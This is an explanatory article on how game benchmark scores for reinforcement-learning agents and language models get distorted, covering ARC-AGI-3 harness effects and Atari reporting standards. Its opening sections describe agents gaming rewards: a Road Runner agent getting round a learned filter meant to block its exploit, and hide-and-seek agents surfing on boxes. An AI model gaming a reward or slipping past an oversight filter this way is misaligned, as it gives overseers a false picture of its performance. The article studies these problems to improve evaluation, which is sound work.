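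Saunders and colleagues tried a more flexible filter for Road Runner. A person watched the first four and a half hours of training and blocked any move that was about to lose a life on level 1. A neural network learned to imitate these decisions and then took over. The filter stopped the usual trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The network didn't block this, probably because it had seen too few similar examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training examples and trained it again. Deaths fell from about 20 in every 10,000 frames to 1.

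### Using a second measure

A second measure works best if the agent doesn't train on it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) applies this idea in a set of small test games. In some of them, the reward differs from what the designers really want, so a separate performance function measures that. With some tuning, Rainbow and another standard agent learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the performance function. The reward alone would have made both agents look successful.

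Second measures have limits too. Someone has to design one for each game, and in a game like Video Pinball it is hard to define progress apart from points. Agents can also learn to maximize the second measure without playing well. If NetHack agents earned credit only for depth, they might learn to run downstairs as fast as possible and die there. Sometimes an exploit raises the second measure along with the score. A count of battles won could have made the StarCraft agents look good, because the built-in AI was fighting for them.

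The level rule that Ecoffet and colleagues used has a smaller gap. It removes sequences that got stuck below the highest level in a run, but would keep one that triggered the curse on the highest level. Another option is to limit the points an agent can get from a loop, as ARC-AGI-3 does by capping the score for each level.

### Repairing the game

Researchers can also remove the bug and test the agent again. If its score drops sharply, most of the original score probably came from the bug. To find out whether the method could learn to play properly, they have to train a new agent on the repaired game.

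Modified games are becoming easier to make. *JAXtari* (2026), a version of the Atari software designed for easy changes, lists 13 modifications for Montezuma's Revenge, including one that removes the enemies and one that lights the dark rooms. None of the 13 targets the treasure room bug, so researchers would still have to write that repair and, as with any change to a game, rerun older agents.

Fixing one bug may also lead the agent to another. In the first version of hide-and-seek, the playing area had no edge, and the hiders won by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. Baker and colleagues enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. The agents then learned to build shelters and use ramps, as the researchers had hoped, but later they also learned to surf on the boxes.

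## How much of a language model's game score comes from the software around it?

The clearest evidence that a language model's game score depends on its harness, the software around it, comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. On games hidden from developers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, although neither harness included instructions on how to play.

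### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would have to work out each game for themselves.

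The foundation, usually known as ARC Prize, divided 135 games into three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play and study
- 55 semi-private games, for testing commercial models
- 55 fully private games, for its own competition.

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the company's servers, so there is a small risk that they will leak. Developers otherwise have no access to them.

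For each ARC-AGI-3 game, ten members of the public made one attempt each. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says they got the same information as the models. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

The human baseline for a level excludes people who got stuck on it, so it describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize correctly states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that some people solved each one.

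### From actions to a score

An agent scores well by completing levels in few actions:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a cap

Because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the baseline, when the level would be worth 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can think or run code for any length of time without losing points.

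Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so the weights add up to 15. The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score |
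|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% or 132% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

Level 2 has two possible scores because the paper contradicts itself. Its text limits a level score to 115%, but its formula limits the ratio of actions to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. The agent's ratio on this level is 1.25, so it reaches the limit either way. Its score for the game is 44.1% under the text and 46.4% under the formula. (It completed levels with 10 of the 15 weight points, so the limit of 66.7% on the whole game makes no difference.)

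The extra credit also lets an agent score 100% without matching people on every level. An agent that earns the maximum on the first four levels can still get full marks if it takes about 20% more actions than the human baseline on the fifth, under the rule described in the text, or about 68% more under the formula.

### Under 1% in March

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the four models on the official leaderboard with 0.50% on the semi-private games, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. In a six-level game, completing only the first level at the human pace earns 4.8%. An agent that did this in about one game out of ten and scored nothing in the rest would get 0.5%.

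The official harness gave the models no tools and a few sentences telling them to win the game and reply with an action. The harness carried each reply over to the next turn.

ARC Prize already knew that a different harness could change a model's score. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, and then tested those harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of the game. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

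ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids well enough to play, which the TR87 result supports. It also concluded that a specially built harness doesn't help on games its builders haven't seen. This is less convincing, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper lists as ones the researchers had worked with. If that list is complete, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game, TR87, and failed on another, BP35, which may simply have been too hard for Opus 4.6.

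Scores with the official harness stayed low for several months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, but by then ARC Prize had changed the instructions to invite models more explicitly to leave themselves notes for the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so ARC Prize kept their old scores. As a result, even scores from the official harness come from tests with different instructions.

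### What GPT-5.6 Sol could remember

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. This puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers looked at the games and found that the official harness made the model forget in two ways.

First, after every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the text a model generates for itself before it replies. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

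Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record had room for only about 42 grids. People need around 50 actions for one level of vc33, a public game. The harness could therefore delete the start of a level before the model reached the end.

OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings changed. The model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn, and when the record grew too long, it received a summary of the older part, a method OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives scores only for the two changes together, so it isn't clear which helped more.

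Neither setting contains any advice about puzzles. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and trains its models to work this way.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

OpenAI's test used public games, so it was unclear whether the improvement would also appear on hidden ones. ARC Prize tested this in September with GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write in its visible replies. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

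ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
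| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores are each the best of six, and they come from different effort levels. Comparing them doesn't exaggerate the effect of the harness much, since the gap at the same effort level is between 36 and 81 points. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error of a 62.7% average over 55 games would be about 6.5 points even if every game had scored either 0% or 100%.

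Chance could explain the differences between the six Provider Adapter scores, which are all within about three points of each other, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. Their average, 98.3%, is probably a better estimate of what Astra can do than the highest score, 99.9%, because picking the highest of several scores favors lucky runs. With the standard harness, however, effort clearly affects the score, and the best score reflects the effort setting more than luck.

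Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in its visible reply. The standard harness keeps those replies, so the model would have more of its earlier reasoning available on later turns.

A headline in The Next Web, over an article by Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The harness doesn't choose any moves, and the same two settings had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games. Astra needed both its own ability and a harness that let it use that ability. (Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so some early accounts may give different figures.)

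### What a test costs

Astra's runs with the standard harness cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning effort as with the maximum. This is probably because a model that understands the game sooner makes fewer moves, and the model has to read the game's history again for each move, which costs money. Runs with the Provider Adapter, the other harness, cost less at every effort level. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that companies charge for) with the Provider Adapter.

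Astra's best result cost about $342 per game. The human testers cost ARC Prize about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. These prices and wages could change quickly, and they don't affect the score, which counts only actions. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Cost also explains why little is known about how much these scores vary. The 12 runs in the table cost about $358,500 altogether, so ten repetitions of each would cost over $3.5 million. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but every run in the table cost more.

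A spending limit can affect a comparison, because a cheaper model gets to make more moves than an equally able but more expensive one before the money runs out. Opus 4.8 went over $10,000 on its 55 games, so ARC Prize planned a spending limit for each game.

### Results since September

Several other models have since scored above 96%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol in September and 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%. Other recent models scored much lower, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

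The scores at the top are too close to rank the models reliably. GPT-6.2's lead over Fable 5.2 is about one and a quarter games out of 55, and ARC Prize runs the test once.

With the standard harness, the gaps are wider and the order changes. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's results table |
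|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is first in one column and 11 points behind Fable 5.2 in the other. Gemini 4 Argon scores almost the same as Fable 5.2 in the results table but 31 points lower with the standard harness. The results table gives only the higher ARC-AGI-3 score for each of the three models. That score comes from the Provider Adapter for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, and presumably for Fable 5.2 too.

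The higher scores are the better measure of how well these models can play, but they no longer show a difference between them. The models still score differently with the standard harness, partly because of how well each one takes notes.

### Harnesses that reach 99% on the public games

Independent developers have built harnesses that do much more than preserve a model's memory. One of the best known is Schema. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe how it works:

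1. The model turns the grid into a list of objects and their properties.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change them.
3. The harness checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model corrects its mistakes.
4. The model plans its moves inside the program before making them in the real game.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, and 95.35% with Schema. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the model a method and tools, and a smaller part came from letting it remember.

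Schema's best result, 98.98%, used two other models. Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, the newer Fable 5 played that game too, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score. The 95.35% result followed the same rule, except that Sol replayed its own low-scoring games at a higher effort level.

Part of the improvement from a second attempt is real, because the second player was stronger. But the rule can only raise a game's score, so luck also adds to the improvement. The rule also ignores the actions used in the first attempt. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the agent takes 20 on its first attempt and 10 on its second. The rule gives it 100% for the level, but counting all 30 actions would give it 11%. An agent facing a new game also couldn't apply this rule by itself. It could detect that it had failed to finish a level, but not that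 its score was below 80, because it has access to neither its score nor the human baseline.

Zeng and colleagues state the rule and say that ARC Prize has not verified their scores. A reader who sees only "99%" could still assume that one model played each game once.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists many more harnesses for the public games, with scores reported by their developers:

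| Harness | Date in 2026 | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam | May | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw, adapted by ARC Prize | May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| NOOA, from Nvidia's labs | July | 85.1% | $332 |
| baseline1 | July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | July | 100% | $2,986 |

Three of NOOA's developers had also worked on DreamTeam. In about two months, their score more than doubled while the cost fell by 98%. Newer models may account for some of this improvement, so we can't tell from the table how much each harness contributed. But DreamTeam, baseline1 and Tycho, like Schema, all have the model write a working simulation of the game and use it to plan.

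ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the real game, so planning in such a program doesn't add to an agent's action count. An agent can try thousands of simulated moves and then make only the best ten in the game. As with SimPLe's practice in a predicted game, counting only real moves is reasonable if mistakes in the real game are what matter. But the human testers had no way to run a program, so their action counts aren't directly comparable with the agent's.

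Public games also allow simpler shortcuts. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying moves recorded from human players, much as the Brute replayed its best sequences in Atari. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that completed all 183 levels and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then read the manuals and scored 96.42%. This demonstrates that one model can teach another, but Gemini was no longer working out the games for itself.

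### GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Opus 5

OpenAI published its 38.3% score for GPT-5.6 Sol five days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.16%. Sol's score is from the 25 public games and Opus 5's is from the 55 semi-private ones, so the two scores don't show that Sol is better. The Decoder nonetheless presented OpenAI's result as a claim that Sol beats Opus 5.

The published scores don't show whether Sol would outscore Opus 5 on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize describes the public games as materially easier than the semi-private ones in its paper, but as harder in its current testing policy. They were easier for Sol, at least with the official harness, where it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. If the current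 policy is right, Sol would score higher on them than the 38.3% it scored on the public games, and would beat Opus 5.

The tests also differed in that Sol ran with OpenAI's own settings at maximum effort, while Opus 5 took ARC Prize's official test at only high effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the lower effort level to a lack of time. The Decoder adds that people disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older connection that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, even two scores from the official harness might not have been fully comparable.

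A fair comparison would have both models play the same hidden games, once with identical harnesses and once with the settings each company recommends.

### Human know-how or a removed handicap?

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what a better harness adds. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so being good at one particular task is not enough. ARC Prize's view follows from this definition. If engineers study the games and write a strategy into the harness, some of the intelligence in the score is theirs. ARC Prize wants to know how a model handles a problem nobody has prepared it for, and it argues that a future general AI won't need people to build special software for each new task.

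OpenAI replies that no test measures a model alone. The official harness also involved design choices, including discarding the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's customers don't use its models that way, so the company argues that such a test will understate what the models can do. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its argument may still be right.

The GPT-6 Astra results are the best test of these two views. Human know-how can't explain the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, because the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games and OpenAI's engineers had not seen them. Practice on similar games during training might have raised both scores, but it wouldn't obviously explain the gap between them. In this case, OpenAI seems to be right that the standard harness was limiting the model's performance.

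The human testers had no notepad or computer, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their situation than the standard harness is. A harness that lets the model write and run programs is further from it, and ARC Prize reasonably treats results from such a harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The evidence on specially built harnesses is less clear. Most of their scores come from the 25 public games, where a method fitted to those games can score as well as a good general method. The one strong result on hidden games comes from Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% on the fully private set. The same group had won a 2025 trial competition, which had only three hidden games, with 12.58%. A system built for ARC-AGI-3 can therefore do well on ARC-AGI-3 games that its builders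 have never seen.

This weakens ARC Prize's claim that the benefit of such systems doesn't carry over to unseen games, but not its wider objection. The paper distinguishes fitting a system to particular games from fitting it to this whole type of game. Testing on hidden games can detect only the first problem, because those games have the same grid, controls and scoring. To find out whether Tufa Labs' system or Schema has a more general ability, someone would have to try it on a different kind of problem without rebuilding it.

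The standard harness is useful because it gives every model the same minimal conditions and makes each one decide what to write down. Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and its planned moves. Some real tasks also require an agent to leave good notes for a successor that remembers nothing else. But 62.7% is a poor estimate of how well Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, which the benchmark was designed to measure.

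ARC Prize has since accepted part of OpenAI's argument. In July it defended its official scores by saying they used no provider's special settings. Since September it has reported results from both harnesses, which it says measure different things.

### Pokémon and other commercial games

GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using pictures of the screen, without a harness that read the game's data for it, and later scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The difference is partly due to scoring, because a model can finish Pokémon however many moves it wastes, while an agent that takes five times as many actions as a person on ARC-AGI-3 gets almost no credit. Pokémon FireRed is also an old and popular game, so guides to it are probably in the model's training text.

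The card game Slay the Spire 2 avoids some of the second problem because it came out after the model's training data ended. OpenAI points to a video by Ethan Mollick in which Sol, using Codex, beats one of the game's randomised daily challenges, though this is a single run.

Researchers have also used Pokémon to test whether people need to put their own knowledge into a harness. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that starts without memories, special tools or advice about the game. As the model plays, it saves notes, writes reusable skills and rewrites its own instructions. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, the system reached early and middle stages about as efficiently as a hand-designed harness. The model had replaced at least some of the human knowledge with its own, although the test didn't cover the later parts of either game.

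The same approach did less well on unfamiliar puzzles. Continual Harness scored 20.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games at a cost of $774. Its developers submitted that result in June. Within six weeks, three other harnesses had scored 99% or more on the same games.

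## Which reporting rules would make comparisons trustworthy?

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 led to a rule that reports should give the scores from both harnesses and label each one. Researchers have also proposed rules against most other distortions, starting with rules for Atari in 2017. A team can apply such rules to its own experiments, or an outside organisation can run the tests and enforce them.

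### Five standards for Atari research

Toromanoff and colleagues turned their criticisms of Atari testing into a procedure called SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning). It builds on the rules Machado and colleagues proposed two years earlier. Later papers deal more with statistics, tuning and disclosure than with the game.

| Source | Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves |
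|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues | Average the last 100 training episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames | Picking a lucky checkpoint or hiding a later collapse | An agent loses points for exploring while it learns |
| Machado and colleagues | Choose settings on separate games | Settings fitted to the test games | Researchers reuse the same 60 or so games for years |
| Toromanoff and colleagues (SABER) | Give every agent all 18 actions and no signal when it loses a life | Unequal hints about the game | Frameskip and image processing can still differ |
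| Toromanoff and colleagues (SABER) | Set no time limit, but stop a game after five minutes without reward | Scores that depend on when the clock stopped | An agent can collect small rewards in a loop for hours |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Report the interquartile mean with an interval, and the spread of all scores | Mistaking luck or one extreme game for progress | Intervals from three runs are too narrow |
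| Patterson and colleagues | Tune every method, then test the chosen settings with new runs | Lucky settings and neglected baselines | The result depends on which settings the team tried |
| Castro | State the game settings, discount factors, training length and choice of games, and analyse each game separately | Hidden differences between papers | Two papers can disclose different settings and remain incomparable |

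A team can fully follow one of these standards and still publish a misleading comparison. SABER, for instance, lists game settings but doesn't specify how many runs to do. One run of one agent on all 61 games took about a year of graphics-processor time, so Toromanoff and colleagues trained only once on most games. They also tuned one setting of their improved agent on five games and then counted those games in its overall result, although the rule about separate tuning games would have excluded them.

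Machado and colleagues also addressed how to measure the length of training. In the first Atari results, every agent trained for a fixed number of episodes. Good players survive longer, so an agent that learned quickly got more practice, which could increase its lead. Measuring training in frames, including skipped ones, removes this advantage.

Some of the rules have different aims. Agarwal and colleagues want a better average over all the games, while Castro, who co-wrote their paper, now wants researchers to rely less on averages. A team can satisfy both by publishing the score of every run in every game, because readers can then calculate whichever average they prefer.

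Castro also wants papers to state two discount factors, one for training and one for the final score. Most agents learn to maximise discounted rewards, but researchers then add up their points without a discount. Two agents trained with different discount factors therefore have somewhat different objectives, and neither objective exactly matches the score in the results table.

### Repeating a published comparison

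Patterson and colleagues applied their own advice to a well-known 2018 result. The original paper introduced Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method for controlling simulated robots, and reported, based on five runs, that SAC beat an older method, DDPG. Patterson and colleagues repeated one of the tasks, in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, with 30 runs per method.

Researchers who tried to reproduce SAC's published results first got a lower average and a wider spread. In the developers' code, they found several examples that made the agent move at random for its first 10,000 steps, which the SAC paper had not mentioned. Adding this phase brought the average close to the published figure, but the runs still varied more than the published ones. When the researchers kept only the best 5 of their 30 runs, the spread came closer too. This doesn't prove that SAC's developers picked their runs,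 because five ordinary runs can also agree by chance.

They then gave DDPG better settings. Without the random phase in either method, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC on this task and probably better. A possible software bug may also have held DDPG back in the original comparison. A full list of settings and a properly tuned baseline would have revealed these problems, while an interval around SAC's average would not have.

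Patterson and colleagues also simulated 1,000 research projects that tuned DQN on MountainCar. In about 96% of them, the winning settings' measured score was higher than their true average. Retesting the winner with new runs avoids reporting that lucky score, but doesn't guarantee that the team chose the best settings.

### How far researchers comply

The best counts of runs per paper are several years old. Agarwal and colleagues listed 18 earlier papers with results on Atari 100k. Six used three runs, nine used five, two used ten and one used twenty. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that none of the papers had enough runs for a reliable median.

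Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Of 144 papers that were not purely theoretical, 131 compared performance on benchmarks, but only 51 included an experiment designed to find out how a method works. Jordan and colleagues say few researchers have adopted the stricter procedures because they are complicated and expensive. But their survey didn't count how many papers followed each rule.

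Castro says that tuning on games separate from the test games, as the first ALE paper did in 2013, has become less common. Researchers also use different subsets of the games to save computing time, and the choice of subset can change which method ranks first.

Some recent papers do better. *MHWA*, the 2026 paper with the three Atlantis runs, published every run with a bootstrap interval, though it had too few runs for the interval to be reliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, tested 20 seeds before choosing ten for its main results. These examples suggest that researchers are quicker to adopt new ways of analysing their runs than to do more runs, but a few papers aren't enough to show how common either practice is.

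### ARC Prize as an outside examiner

An outside examiner can enforce rules that a journal or conference can only recommend. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation runs the official tests itself, so a company can't try a model ten times and submit its best score. ARC Prize publishes the result for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's release, and a sponsor can't delay it further. (The deadline wouldn't apply to a model that the company never releases.)

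To protect the hidden games, ARC Prize bars companies from keeping any data from the tests and plans to replace the whole benchmark roughly once a year. It publishes its testing software and each model's reasoning level, token limit and any tools. It also labels the harness used for each result, reports costs at retail prices and publishes replays of the model's moves. Outsiders can check the replays for exploits, but a replay of a hidden game also reveals part of that game.

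AI companies are among the ARC Prize foundation's donors, which creates a conflict of interest. The foundation names its donors and gives them no special access to hidden games. Staff and board members who own shares in a company whose models the foundation tests, advise it, or have worked or expect to work there must disclose this and take no part in decisions about that company's results. Three outside academics review the policy, but they don't check individual scores.

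Outside developers can ask ARC Prize to verify a system they have tested on the public games. ARC Prize accepts the new score only if the public and semi-private scores are close enough, which for ARC-AGI-3 means within 15 percentage points. This would catch a harness that replays recorded moves, because it would score 100% on the public games and almost nothing on the others. But the rule is weak for low scores and odd for some high ones:

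| Public score | Semi-private score | Difference | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 98 points | No |
| 14% | 0% | 14 points | Yes |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | No |

The second system passes even though it may have learned nothing beyond the public games, while the third fails despite doing better on games its developers have never seen than on the public ones, which is the opposite of overfitting.

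The rule also depends on which set is harder, and ARC Prize's paper and current policy differ on that. In the policy, ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked. That works if the public games are easier, because a leak would raise the lower semi-private scores towards the public ones. But if the semi-private games are easier, as they are according to the current policy, a leak would raise the scores that are already higher and widen the gap.

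The policy's other weak points are its reliance on single runs and its unexplained exceptions to the $10,000 limit. All 12 of GPT-6 Astra's published runs exceeded that limit, as did an earlier $40,000 semi-private run on ARC-AGI-1, from 2024, listed on ARC Prize's leaderboard for outside developers.

Despite these faults, the policy exposes many of the problems. The cost of Astra's runs is public only because ARC Prize reports it.

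### Ranking models by having them play each other

Kaggle Game Arena avoids a fixed target by having language models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced it in August 2025 with a chess contest between eight models. The contest was a knockout, but Google based the official ranking on a separate tournament in which each pair of models played more than a hundred games.

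The separate tournament is a much better test. A model with a 70% chance of beating each opponent would win three knockout rounds in a row only 34% of the time (0.7³ = 0.343). Even if two equal models play 100 games without draws, the standard error of each one's win rate is 5 percentage points, so a result of 55 to 45 is weak evidence that the winner is better.

Google publishes the harnesses and the game software, which is especially important because it also develops models that could compete. A ranking of this kind can't reach a ceiling, because the opponents improve too, but it shows only how models compare with one another. Google noted at the launch that specialised programs such as the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading language model, so the winner could still play chess poorly compared with other software.

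Competitions can also separate abilities that a single score would mix. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with two tracks. In the Battling Track, agents battle without knowing everything about the opponent's team. In the Speedrunning Track, they play through a long Pokémon adventure, which tests planning over many steps. This track rewards speed, so wasted moves count against an agent, which they did not in earlier Pokémon demonstrations.

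A contest's rankings can also depend on who enters. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition for language-model agents with 944 entries from 76 teams, split into a division for efficient agents and one with no limit on resources. In games of deception, such as spotting a hidden traitor, the two divisions produced different rankings, partly because their agents faced different opponents. The organisers therefore compare agents mainly within a division. Teams averaged about 12 entries each, so a team's best score could also overstate its agent's ability unless the finalists play a fresh set of games.

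### Making new games for each test

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player betting games, something like unfamiliar versions of poker, so developers can't memorise them in advance. In one of them, each player gets three cards from an eight-card deck and can risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card. A pair of jacks is worth extra at the end, and each king loses points.

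The program rejects games that are too long or favour one seat too much. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible from one another. Twelve language models then played 40,412 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither gained from the better position.

GPT-6 Astra finished first, winning 0.72 chips per game more than the average model, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.94. GPT-5.4 was second with 0.64 and an interval from 0.55 to 0.73. These intervals overlap, and Shadarevian and colleagues say Astra may not really be ahead of the next three models. The order also changed somewhat when they scored models by wins instead of chips.

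The researchers calculated perfect play for 27 of the games, which gave them a reference point that doesn't depend on human testers. The hardest games were too large to solve. Five leading models roughly broke even against a perfect opponent, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. This shows that the leaders make few costly mistakes in those 27 games, but it doesn't measure how well they would exploit a weak opponent.

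The rankings carried over to new games. Strengths estimated from the first 50 games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with results on ten new ones, where 1 means the same order. On six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. This consistency is better evidence of general ability than a high score on one fixed set of games, although all the games came from the same software and had only two players.

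Generating games introduces its own errors. Checks after the tournament found a significant software bug and 12 rulebooks that misstated when a hidden cost was charged. Replaying the affected matches moved no model more than one place in the ranking. Both players in each match had faced the same faults, which probably limited their effect on the results.

Generated games are easier to share than ARC Prize's hidden ones. Researchers can recreate each game exactly from a number and a saved configuration, so they can publish the games after a test for others to check and generate new ones for the next test. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar betting games. The model wouldn't have memorised the test, but the model's score would be a poor guide to how well it plays other kinds of games.

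### Can researchers afford enough runs?

Jordan and colleagues make the strongest case that reliable rankings take too much computation. They ran each of eight learning algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks, more than 37 million runs in total, to establish how well each algorithm performed. They then drew small samples from these results to imitate ordinary studies. They conclude that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. Under a stricter way of weighting the tasks, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, unless that algorithm led on every task.

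This requirement is much higher than the ten runs that gave roughly accurate intervals in the Atari 100k study. Neither number is a universal minimum, because the two teams used different averages and standards. Jordan and colleagues used the ordinary mean, which includes every failure, and wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. Agarwal and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which varies less.

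Each additional run also helps less than the one before. In *CRAX*, the average width of the interval fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, three runs happened to give such similar results that the interval was narrower than with 20, so a team that stopped at three would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Patterson and colleagues argue that a small budget doesn't excuse a weak experiment. In their rat analogy, a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research. Similarly, a reinforcement learning team could use simpler tasks. It could also give both methods the same random starting conditions wherever possible, so that some of the luck cancels out in the comparison.

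Jordan and colleagues suggest asking why a method works. In one experiment, they placed agents in a small maze and measured whether different ways of exploring improved the agents' decisions everywhere or only along their usual route. Starting the agent in rarely visited places improved its decisions across more of the maze, which a table of final scores would not have shown. The experiment took 100 runs per method, which takes little compute in a small maze.

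Sharing results can reduce the work needed to produce baselines. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) provides a large public collection of recorded training runs, so researchers don't have to repeat every old experiment or rely on a single number copied from a paper. These runs are useful only if the game settings match and the old method was tuned well, as the SAC comparison showed.

A team that can't afford more runs therefore has good reason to make a smaller claim, but it should still report how many runs it did and how it chose them, because reporting this adds no expense.

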